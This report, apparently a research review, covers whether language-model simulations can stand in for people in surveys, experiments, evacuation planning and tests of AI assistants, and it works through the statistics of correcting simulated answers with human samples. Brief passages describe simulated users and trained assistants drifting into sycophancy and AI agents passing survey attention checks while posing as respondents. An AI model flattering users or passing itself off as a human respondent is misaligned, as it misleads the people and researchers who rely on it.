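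Manning and Horton then varied six features of the game, such as the range of numbers and the bonus rule, to produce 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the tuned simulation assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the untuned model did. It assigned 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theoretic solution, and 1.48 times as much as an established behavioral model of how far ahead people think. Because the games were a random sample, these averages and their confidence intervals apply to the whole set, including the 881,820 games that nobody played.

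The guarantee covers only which method predicts better on average across the set of games. The prediction for any one game could still be inaccurate, and the guarantee doesn't extend to situations outside the set, such as salary negotiations.

A company could do something similar with a survey. Suppose it wants to test 40 products at 10 prices with 5 descriptions, or 2,000 combinations, and it asks people about 200 combinations chosen at random. If the simulation is off by more than 10 points on 20 of the 200, the company can expect errors that large on roughly 6% to 14% of the other 1,800, but it won't know which ones.

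### Predicting one set of answers from another

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model given a person's views on some topics can predict their views on others. It used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. The prompt contained five demographic facts about each person and their answers to 28 questions, and the model predicted their answers to 14 others. The table shows the share of predictions that exactly matched the person's answer.

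| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Gemma3, 27 billion parameters | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 52.1% |
| Random forest, a statistical method, on demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues emphasize that the best language model reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without any training on Taiwanese answers. But predicting the most common answer for everyone reaches 80% of the random forest's accuracy. The best model closed a little under half of the gap between that baseline and the random forest.

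Accuracy also varied a lot by topic:

| Topic | Language models, average | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Trust in institutions | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Economic outlook | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Independence from or unification with China | 23.3% | 56.1% |

The models did best where party loyalty largely determines the answer. On the most important issue in Taiwanese politics, they were right less than half as often as the random forest. The question used an 11-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, but the random forest was scored on the same scale. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training may also make the models evasive on this subject. The evidence is mixed, since removing that training improved Gemma3's accuracy on the question but reduced gpt-oss's.

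Despite its name, the cross-survey transfer test covers questions within a single survey. The prompt included at least one question closely related to each one being predicted. For example, the model predicted trust in the executive branch from trust in two other institutions. The prompt also listed how the whole population had answered, which nobody would know for a new question. Both choices make the test easier than real use, so 52% is probably optimistic for a survey that nobody has run.

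A method can also guess the answers to new questions that closely resemble known ones by assuming that people answer similar questions similarly, without knowing anything about the subject. *LLMs as survey respondents* therefore compares language models with baselines that use only the similarity in wording between questions. Beating such a baseline would be better evidence of transfer than beating one that always predicts the most common answer.

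Ku and colleagues consider the method useful for piloting questionnaires and not accurate enough to replace a survey, which fits their numbers.

### From a routine exit to a bomb threat

Decision makers extend their trust to new cases too, often without a formal test. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for 16 months with five university staff members responsible for emergencies. Their first prototype simulated 100 students spreading misinformation online during a lockdown. The staff doubted its value because they had no records to check it against. The project then moved to the graduation ceremony, an annual event that anyone can watch.

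The final version simulated about 13,000 students, relatives and coordinators leaving the stadium. GPT-4.1 made their decisions and a conventional program moved them. One of the staff said the simulated exit "mirrored the 20 minutes" of a normal ceremony, which gave them "some baseline trust". The staff then used the simulation for severe weather and bomb threats, a step Li and colleagues call a "trust bootstrap".

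In the severe weather scenario, opening an extra exit let 80% of the crowd leave in 23% less time, while moving the coordinators made little difference. The university began reviewing whether the exit was feasible. It also adopted two other changes: training coordinators to direct distant as well as nearby groups during a localized threat, and writing separate procedures for different kinds of emergency.

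The routine exit justifies some of this trust because it tests the stadium's layout and where crowds jam, which largely determine the benefit of the extra exit. It provides no evidence about whether frightened people follow instructions, turn back for their families or all run the same way. Many models that disagree about this behavior could reproduce the same 20 minutes. A simulated evacuation time for a bomb threat is therefore much less credible than the finding about where the crowd gets stuck.

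The match with the ceremony is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers watched the May 2025 ceremony, noticed that students stopped to find their relatives, and added relatives to the simulation. The staff then judged the new version against their experience of the same event. This comparison is closer to calibration than to validation, and the next year's ceremony would be a better test.

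Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed people under a real threat and did not test whether the adopted changes make evacuations safer. Those changes concern training and procedures, which the staff could also judge from experience, so the simulation was not the only support for them. Relying on the simulation to decide how many exits are enough would be harder to justify.

### Exploring with simulations and confirming with people

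Those who defend small steps to new questions reasonably reply to Hullman and colleagues that a pilot study doesn't need a guarantee, because a false lead wastes only a little time. Human data don't always transfer well either. Manning and Horton recruited new players online for four variants of the game. In two of the variants, the tuned simulation predicted the new players' choices better than the students' choices in the original experiment did. Someone without data on the new question has to extrapolate from something, and a simulation may be the best option available.

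A change to a question that seems small to a person may greatly affect a model's accuracy. Ludwig and colleagues cite an older model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32 but not (7/5)x + 31. A person who can do one can do the other, but the first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common online. A change in subject matter can have a similar effect. Hullman and colleagues report that the share of main effects that models reproduced in Cui and colleagues' replications fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

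The alternative is to simulate first, then confirm the promising results with people. Suppose a health agency has 100 draft messages, of which 10 work, and can test only 20 on people. If it picks 20 at random, it will find two that work on average. If a simulation flags 8 of the 10 that work and 36 of the 90 that don't, testing a random 20 of the 44 flagged messages will find between three and four that work on average. The human test also weeds out the flagged messages that don't work.

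However, human tests of the flagged messages can't find the two good ones that the simulation missed. Hullman and colleagues warn that behavioral studies often look for small effects, which simulations are most likely to get wrong. In one set of simulated social situations, such as bargaining over a mug, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

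Hullman and colleagues propose that research groups routinely publish their simulated results next to the human ones, so that others can learn how reliable simulated rankings are in each field. The agency could add to this record by using a few of its 20 tests on randomly chosen messages that the simulation rejected. These tests would reveal little in one campaign, but over many campaigns they would show how often the simulation rejects messages that work.

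## How can a small human sample correct simulated answers, and how much does it save?

A researcher can ask a few hundred people the question that the simulated respondents answered, measure how far the two sets of answers differ on average, and subtract that difference from the simulated average. This removes the systematic error from the estimate, provided the people come from the right population. But with the language models tested so far, adding simulated answers to the human sample has usually improved the estimate less than interviewing 10% more people would, and sometimes not at all.

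### More simulated answers, same gap

Take the earlier example of 52% real support and 60% simulated support, a gap of 8 points. With k simulated answers, the typical error of the simulated share is:

typical error = √(gap² + σ²/k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, about 49 points. The typical error falls from 9.4 points with 100 answers to 8.1 with 1,000 and 8.0 with a million, because adding simulated answers reduces the noise but not the gap.

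As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In this example, the interval no longer reaches 52% with more than about 144 answers, so using more would be a mistake.

### Choosing how many simulated answers to use

Nobody knows the gap for a new question. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, therefore estimate a safe number of simulated answers from similar questions that people have already answered. For a 95% interval, the procedure is:

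1. Simulate many answers to each of the old questions.
2. For each question and each number k, compute an interval from the first k simulated answers.
3. For each k, count the share of questions on which the interval misses people's average answer.
4. Choose the largest k for which this share is at most 2.5%, both at that k and at every smaller one.
5. Simulate k answers to the new question and report their interval.

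The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages also come from samples. If an interval lies entirely above the true average and the human sample average is also too high, the sample average may fall inside the interval, and the researcher won't notice the miss. A sample average is about equally likely to be too high or too low, so the researcher will count at least about half of the real misses.

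The intervals also need to be wider than usual. An ordinary interval allows only for sampling noise, so if there is any gap at all, it contains the true value less than 95% of the time, whatever the value of k. Huang and colleagues multiply the variance by a factor C, which gives:

simulated average ± 1.96 × s × √(C/k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the k simulated answers. In their experiments, C was 2.

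With m old questions, the interval contains the true value with probability at least about 95% − √(2/m). For 231 questions, that is 86%. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model leads to a small k and a wide interval. It requires the old and new questions to be random draws from the same pool, a condition Manning and Horton met by drawing their games at random. It also holds only on average over many questions, so the interval for any one question could still be wrong.

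### The number of people a model is worth

Huang and colleagues interpret the chosen k divided by C as the number of real people the model is worth. They compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. In this analogy, the model contains a fixed panel of randomly chosen people, and each simulated answer comes from one of them. If the panel has 50 members, a million queries would reveal its average almost exactly, but that average would still be only as accurate as a survey of 50 people.

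For yes-no questions on which simulated opinion is fairly evenly split, their theory implies roughly:

number of people ≈ 0.96 / gap²

The gap here is the error the model exceeds on about 5% of questions. A gap of 10 points makes the model worth about 96 people, and 20 points makes it worth 24. The number of people therefore depends on the model's errors on its hardest questions, and halving those errors quadruples it.

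Huang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B. On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o did best, with answers worth those of about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 412 school mathematics questions, which the models had to answer as pupils would, no model's answers were worth those of more than about 20 pupils. It may be hard to get a 12-year-old's mistakes from a model that can solve the problem.

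The experiments used a more cautious interval formula than the one above. It gives wider intervals, which allow a larger k, so these headcounts are generous. For GPT-4o, 58 people correspond to 116 simulated answers, for which the cautious formula gives an interval of at least ±0.36 on an opinion scale from −1 to 1. Few pollsters could use an interval that wide. The headcounts are more useful for comparing models and subjects than as literal numbers of people, and none of the eight models is a current leading one.

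*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) also reports an equivalent sample size, but defines it differently, as the amount of data from the survey itself that a model's existing knowledge can replace when the task is to predict individuals. For a US household survey, this was about 20 observations for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. An equivalent sample size therefore means little unless the question and purpose are specified.

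### Correcting the average with prediction-powered inference

Huang and colleagues infer the likely gap from other questions. A researcher who can interview some people about the new question can measure the gap directly. The main method for this is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

It uses two groups from the same population. The researcher interviews the first group and also simulates an answer for each person in it. For the second group, which is much larger, the researcher has only background information, for example from a census file, and simulates all the answers. The estimate is:

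estimate = simulated average in the large group + (real average − simulated average in the interviewed group)

Suppose 53% of 500 interviewed people support a policy, but simulated answers for the same people show 61% support. In the large group, simulated support is 60%. Correcting for the 8-point overstatement gives an estimate of 60 + (53 − 61) = 52%. This is one point below the interview result because the simulated answers suggest that the 500 people happen to be slightly more favorable than the population.

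The method works however biased the model is. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, show why in one line, where y is a person's real answer, s is the simulated one and E is the average over the population:

E(s) + E(y − s) = E(y)

The second term subtracts what the model adds to the first. For averages, the method follows the logic of the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used for decades.

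### The tuning weight and the squared correlation

The correction removes bias, but it can add noise. Later versions of the method therefore include a weight, λ (lambda), which sets how much the simulation counts:

estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average in the large group − simulated average in the interviewed group)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and λ = 0 gives the interview result alone. In the example, λ = 0.3 gives 53 + 0.3 × (60 − 61) = 52.7%.

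If the large group is big enough for its sampling noise not to matter, the variance of the estimate with n interviews is:

variance = (σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_s + λ²σ_s²) / n

Here σ_y and σ_s are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them across people. The middle term is the benefit of using the simulation, and the last term is the noise it adds. The variance is lowest when:

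λ = ρσ_y / σ_s

Putting this weight back into the formula gives:

variance = σ_y² × (1 − ρ²) / n

An estimate from n interviews alone has a variance of σ_y²/n. Adding simulated answers can reduce that variance by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human answers. At that maximum, the n interviews give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) interviews alone.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | What 1,000 interviews are worth, at best | Share of a human sample that simulation could replace, at best |
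|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 1,010 | 1% |
| 0.26 | 1,072 | 7% |
| 0.32 | 1,114 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 1,333 | 25% |
| 0.71 | about 2,000 | 50% |

Simulated answers must have a correlation above about 0.32 with real answers to replace a tenth of the interviews, and above about 0.71 to replace half. The average gap between simulated and real answers does not affect the savings. A simulation that is 30 points too high for everybody saves as many interviews as one that is right on average, as long as both correlate equally well with the real answers.

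Giving the simulation full weight (λ = 1) can be worse than ignoring it. If the correlation between simulated and real answers is 0.26 and both vary equally, full weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − 0.52 + 1 = 1.48, so 1,000 interviews give only as much precision as 676 would without the simulation. The best weight in this case would be 0.26.

The group with only simulated answers also has to be large. If it has N people and n people are interviewed, the variance falls by at most ρ² / (1 + n/N), which is half of ρ² when the two groups are the same size. Suppose a study planned 1,000 interviews and completed 900. If simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.35, simulated answers for 4,000 other people would restore the planned precision. At 0.32 it would take 37,500 people, and below 0.316 no number is enough. This is a serious obstacle for digital twins, because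 each additional twin requires extensive data from another real person, and Twin-2K-500 has only 2,058 people.

### Related methods and shared assumptions

Egami and colleagues developed a related method called design-based supervised learning. According to Hullman and colleagues, it starts from the simulated average and corrects it using answers from people whose chances of being interviewed are known. If younger people were twice as likely to be interviewed as older people, each older person's correction counts twice as much as a younger person's. When everyone has the same chance, the method gives the same estimate of an average as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1.

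Broska and colleagues' mixed-subjects design applies prediction-powered inference to planning experiments, so a researcher can find the cheapest mix of human and simulated participants that reaches a given precision. Ludwig and colleagues use the interviews to learn how the model's error depends on a person's characteristics, then subtract the predicted error from each simulated answer.

All these methods need the interviewed people to represent the target population, either directly or after weighting. If supporters of a policy are more willing to be interviewed, the correction moves the estimate towards the supporters' view. Wei and Zhu stress that the method does not correct for nonresponse. Hullman and colleagues describe a version by Guerdan and colleagues for convenience samples, such as students or online volunteers. This version remains valid as long as the researcher correctly models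 either who ends up in the sample or how people answer.

The correction also requires interviews that played no part in building the simulation. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on 200 people's answers and then uses those same answers for the correction, the model will fit those people unusually well and the correction will be too small. Online panels add a newer risk. AI agents can pass common attention checks, so some of the answers used to correct the simulation may themselves come from language models.

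Hullman and colleagues also warn that the guarantee applies to the average over many samples, so any single correction can be off. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal threshold for how many human answers are enough. The number depends on factors such as the response rate, the variability of the answers and the subgroup of interest.

### Gains in corrected surveys

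*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction with 100 human answers per question. One question was about how many calories people had eaten in a day, and the other two, from Pew's panel, were about living standards and the Supreme Court. The simulated answers came from GPT-4o mini and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the three questions. A gain of 4% means that 100 interviews were worth 104.

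| Source of simulated answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, λ = 1 | Error, tuned λ | Gain, λ = 1 | Gain, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 56% | 11% | 4% | −32% | 4% |
| Prompt with persona from earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | −36% | 7% |
| Model fine-tuned on earlier waves | 35% | 7% | 3% | −37% | 2% |
| Model fine-tuned on other survey data | 86% | 19% | 3% | −43% | 1% |

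The correction removed most of the error, but the simulation contributed little to that improvement. The average tuned weight on the simulated answers was 0.15 for the calorie question and 0.3 and 0.05 for the other two, so the final estimates were mostly the averages of the 100 people. The largest gain on a single question was 14%, and gains shrank as the human sample grew from 50 to 200.

Correcting the overall average can also make the estimate for a subgroup worse. The fine-tuned model's calorie estimate was off by 14% for men and 5% for women. One overall correction reduced the error for men to 9% but raised it for women to 7%, because the two groups needed different shifts. A researcher studying women's diets needs a correction estimated from women. The individual simulated answers remain as biased as before, so they are no better for follow-up questions.

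Krsteski and colleagues had 1,000 human answers to use for fine-tuning and correction, and error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and the rest for correction. A survey team with many questions also has to decide how many interviews to use for each. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to decide this before anyone has answered.

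Gains have been similar with larger human samples. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above.

### Reproducing an effect without predicting individuals

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether digital twins could replace some of the people in an experiment. A set of twins has what they call statistical substitutability for a particular quantity if fewer interviews plus the twins' answers give a valid estimate at least as precise as one from the full human sample.

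Twins reduce the uncertainty in a treatment effect only if their answers correlate with people's answers within each condition. Among people who read the same message, those with more favorable twins must tend to be more favorable themselves. It is not enough for people who read message B and their twins to both be more favorable than those who read message A, because that shared difference does not help predict any individual's answer.

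Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioral experiments from Twin-2K-500 using the dataset's published twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows five of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within conditions | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing a choice as a loss or a gain | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
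| Saving 98% of a group or 500 lives | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |
| Judging a policy that favors one's own side | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Seeing a high or low number before estimating a tree's height | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Having already spent money or not | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 | 0.0% |

The twins reproduced the framing effect well but gave almost no information about which people were more affected. Framing is one of the best-known effects in psychology, so a model could plausibly reproduce the average effect from its training text without using the person's profile. In the second experiment, the correlation was the highest of the 12, but the twins' effect was in the wrong direction. The median correlation was 0.028, and 10 of the 12 were below 0.1.

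Wang and colleagues hid 10% of the human answers and tried to make up the loss with twins. They repeated this 500 times for each experiment and never succeeded, because even the best correlation, 0.26, would require keeping at least 93% of the people. In a smaller design, with 114 people out of a planned 128, the replacement appeared to work in 18% of the runs for the best experiment. Much of this is due to chance, because a correlation estimated from 114 people can easily exceed the required 0.33 when the full data give 0.26. In those runs the variance fell by only 2.9% on average, while the design needed about 11%.

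These results come from one set of twins built on an older model. People's answers to some of these tasks may also be close to random from day to day, and no simulation could predict them. But whatever the reason, a correction cannot create information that the simulated answers lack.

### A more favorable test on partisan perceptions

Many of the 12 experiments have no obvious connection to the personal details in a twin's prompt, so Wang and colleagues added a test in which one detail, party membership, was sure to matter. In a 2020 study, Moore-Berg and colleagues had 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans rate both parties on warmth and humanity and guess how the other side would rate them. Each side overestimated the other's hostility by 24 to 38 points, depending on the measure.

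Six models simulated these respondents. The table shows how far their average results were from the human ones, and the correlation with individuals' answers.

| Model | Average error in the four gaps, in points | Average correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15.8 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.0 | 0.195 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.8 | 0.190 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.111 |
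| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.017 |

The correlations are higher than in most of the 12 experiments, but even GPT-5.4's would make a sample of 1,000 people only about as informative as one of 1,052. The model with the most accurate averages was not the best at predicting individuals. GPT-4.1 mini had nearly three times the average error of Qwen3.8, but the two would be about equally useful for a corrected survey.

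### Carrying a correction to another population

The people in Twin-2K-500 never answered the questions about partisan perceptions. Wang and colleagues simulated answers for 1,387 of them and corrected the results with the errors measured on the 2020 respondents. A company would do the same if it measured a model's error on American customers and used it to correct simulated answers for Canadian ones.

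With 500 human answers, the correction cut the gap between GPT-4.1 mini's results and the 2020 figures from 47 points to 3.5. This doesn't show that the corrected results are right for the new group, whose real answers nobody knows. The corrected figure equals the 2020 human result plus the difference between the model's figures for the two groups, so it will be close to the 2020 result whenever the model simulates similar answers for both groups, even if their real answers differ.

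Suppose the model overstates support by 8 points in the first population and by 2 in the second. Subtracting 8 points from the second result leaves it 6 points too low, three times the uncorrected error. Researchers could detect this error only by interviewing people in the second population.

When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight λ from 115 human answers, the estimate's variance also rose for all six models, by 1% to 19% for five of them, and it quadrupled for Llama 4 Scout. When the two simulated averages come from the same population, they are nearly equal, so an error in λ hardly matters. If they differ by 20 points because they come from different populations, an error of 0.2 in λ moves the estimate by 4 points.

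### When the gain is worthwhile

Wei and Zhu argue that small gains add up in large public surveys. They tested 83 questions from two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey, using background information on more than three million people from a census survey. Simulated answers from GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 always raised the effective sample size for estimating averages by less than 3%. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers did better, with gains averaging 7% to 12% and reaching about 36% for health questions such as self-rated health.

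For the 2022 General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents, a gain of 7.5% is equivalent to about 270 extra interviews on a typical question, and the survey has hundreds of questions. Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women after adjusting for age and education.

By these figures, conventional models do better wherever past answers exist. Wei and Zhu think language models could help with new questions, which have no past answers to learn from. For self-rated health, GPT-5 mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers, about as well as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 people. That would make 1,000 interviews as informative as about 1,240 without the predictions, but self-rated health is unusually easy to predict from age and income, and opinions on a new policy are probably harder.

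Hullman and colleagues object that a researcher who has interviewed enough people to estimate the model's error reliably may already have enough data to answer the research question without the model. They think the extra complexity of correcting simulated answers is easier to justify for high-stakes studies with tight budgets, such as trials of health interventions.

Whether simulation saves money depends largely on how much each participant costs. Suppose the correlation is 0.26, so that simulation adds the equivalent of 72 people to a sample of 1,000. The gain is worth $144,000 in a health trial that costs $2,000 per participant, but only $144 in an online survey that costs $2 per respondent. Toubia and colleagues paid participants about $76,000 for the data behind their twins. A single such trial could recover that amount, but it would take more than 500 such surveys to do so.

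## Can simulated users stand in for people in tests of AI systems and in eliciting preferences?

Simulated users can often show an AI developer which of several assistants people prefer on average, provided the assistants differ clearly. They are much worse at predicting what a particular person prefers, and in conversation they are politer, more forthcoming and more alike than people are. A developer who tests or trains on them without checking them against real people may end up with an assistant that suits the simulated users better than the real ones. Even accurate simulations would be open to the objection that they don't give people a say in the system, as consulting people does.

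### Where simulated people enter alignment work

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions and values, depends on human judgments. Developers use simulated people in several roles to supply these judgments.

| Role | What the simulated person does | What happens if the simulation is off |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Picks the better of two answers | The developer releases the version that people like less |
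| Conversation partner | Plays the user over many turns | The assistant passes the test with easy users and fails with impatient ones |
| Source of training preferences | Supplies the choices that the assistant learns to satisfy | The assistant learns the simulator's tastes |
| Stand-in for the public | Answers questions about how AI should behave | The rules reflect views that the public doesn't hold |

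Errors in simulated raters can do more damage in training than in testing. If the raters slightly favor flattering answers, the more flattering of two assistants will score higher in a test. Training on the same raters may make an assistant's answers more flattering with every round, well past the point where people would object.

The simulator and the system under test may also share biases, because both are often language models trained on similar text, and sometimes they are the same model. If both favor long, balanced answers, the simulated user will approve answers that bore real people, and running more simulated conversations will not reveal the problem.

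### Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. A program then checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators.

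The simulators made the agent's job too easy, and it succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators gave all their details at the start, rarely showed frustration, and adjusted to the agent's mistakes without complaining. The people were also acting. They followed a written request and lost nothing if the agent failed, so customers who have really missed a flight may be even harder to serve.

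Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into an index from 0 to 100. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the other groups, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The index hides large differences among the six scores. On communication style, GPT-4o scored 31.5, against 87.4 for people. But the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its success rate with people by only 9.6 points on average across five levels of task difficulty, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. A developer who only needs the success rate might therefore accept a simulated customer whose communication style is unlike a person's.

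A lifelike simulator can also get the success rate wrong. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), people succeeded in 61% of their conversations. When Llama played the user, the simplest method, which gave it no persona, produced a success rate closer to 61% than the more elaborate methods did. The paper recommends comparing outcomes directly instead of inferring them from how natural the simulated user sounds.

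The choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that compared two agents using different simulators could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

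Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans, close to the simulated average of 50%, but the simulation's errors ran in opposite directions on different tasks and partly cancelled out. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks with 60% simulated success, they succeeded 39.0% of the time.

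The sorting method explains part of the first gap. A task went into the hardest group if all five of its simulated runs failed. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks in that group were easier than five failures suggested.

This can't explain the differences between groups of people, because they all drew from the same tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for the white Americans and 18.9 for Indians. A single simulated success rate was used for all of these groups, and it matched some much better than others.

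In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose treating a simulator as an engineering product and testing it and people on matched tasks. When the simulator and a person behave differently, the cause may be the model, a vague persona, an incomplete task description, chance, or how a human role-player interpreted the part, so the simulator isn't always at fault. The researchers use single comparisons to find such causes, not as statistical validation.

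### PRISM-X: one experiment with people and their simulations

Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment on people and on simulations of those people. They invited back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier and had described their values and the AI behavior they wanted. Each person discussed up to four themes, including a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing, with four models side by side, without knowing which was which.

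The four models were a generic Llama model, a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt, one fine-tuned on the pooled preferences of many people, and one fine-tuned on each person's own preferences as well. People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two. After the opening answers, they chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the generic one 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%.

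GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographics and what they had written about themselves. In the first condition, it read the four conversations the participant had held and ranked the models. In the second, it received only the theme, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them. The table compares the simulated rankings with the participant's own. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the six possible pairs.

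| | Same favorite | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| Simulated user held the conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 56% |
| Simulated user read the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | 79% |

The last row compares each person's ranking with the scores out of 100 that they gave the same conversations. They did both in one sitting, so they would probably agree less with themselves a week later. Even so, the simulations were much closer to chance than to this benchmark.

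The overall results look far better. Kirk and colleagues estimated how strongly each group favored each model, and the correlation between people and simulations was 0.98 when GPT-4o held the conversations and 0.99 when it read them. Errors about individuals can average out over 1,855 comparisons. However, a correlation across only four models is a lenient test, and GPT-4o swapped the top two when it read the conversations. People rated those two only 1.46 points apart out of 100. But one of the study's main questions was whether individual tuning beats pooled tuning, and a simulation this coarse couldn't have settled it.

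Randomizing the order of the models was essential. If position had no effect, the model in each of the four positions would win 25% of the time. When people held the conversations, each position won between 23% and 29% of the time. When GPT-4o held them, the model listed first won 44.9% of the time and the one listed last won 7.2%. This 38-point gap is much larger than any difference between the models in people's choices, so a developer who always listed the new version first would nearly always see it win in these simulations.

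The conversations also differed. GPT-4o brought up standard policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news. On a 10-point scale for natural, informal writing, people averaged 7.28 and simulated users 2.27. Simulated users also agreed with and praised the assistant more, with a sycophancy score of 3.41 compared with 1.18 for people.

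This changed how the models under test behaved. In conversations with people, a more flattering message from either side predicted a more flattering reply from the other. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became slightly less so. A developer using simulated users to check whether an assistant and its user drift into mutual flattery would therefore miss the pattern that occurs with people.

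Simulated users favored longer and more sycophantic answers about as much as people did. Fine-tuning on people's preferences had already made the models more sycophantic, and Kirk and colleagues warn that traits which win short-term approval may harm users over time. Even a perfect simulation of people's ratings would favor those traits.

Kirk and colleagues describe their simulator as a widely used but fairly naive method, so their results don't show what a current model with richer information could do. They recommend randomizing the order of options, starting conversations from current news, and adjusting simulated users to talk more like people.

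### Choosing designs and learning a writing style

Designers often show people several versions of a web page or an app screen and ask which they prefer. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) collected 29 such tests, with 78 tasks and 2,073 participants, from the research platform UXtweak. They gave GPT-4.1 the same images and questions. One prompt described the whole audience, and the model wrote 20 people's answers at a time.

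The simulated distribution of choices differed significantly from the real one in 44% of the tasks, and the most popular design was the same in 53%. Random guessing would match the favorite half the time with two designs and less often with more. The simulated votes were also more evenly split. Kuric and colleagues measured this with normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone picks the same design and 1 if the votes are equal. It averaged 0.93 for the simulations and 0.86 for people. With two designs, those values correspond to splits of about 65 to 35 and 72 to 28. A team that sees a near tie in the simulated votes may pick its own favorite even when its users have a clear preference.

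The indecision came partly from the prompt. When GPT-4.1 played one person at a time, entropy fell to 0.28, with nearly all the simulated users picking the same design, and the distributions differed from the real ones in 91% of the tasks. Detailed personas did not produce significantly different results from generic ones. The reasons the model gave were often generic, and it sometimes praised the visibility of buttons that looked the same in every option.

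The tests averaged about 70 participants, too few to detect modest differences, so some of the 56% of tasks without a significant difference are poor matches. The human favorite is also uncertain when the human vote is close. GPT-5.2 matched the favorite in 65% of the tasks, but the researchers found no significant improvement over GPT-4.1. All three researchers work for UXtweak, which helps companies test designs on people and so has an interest in the result.

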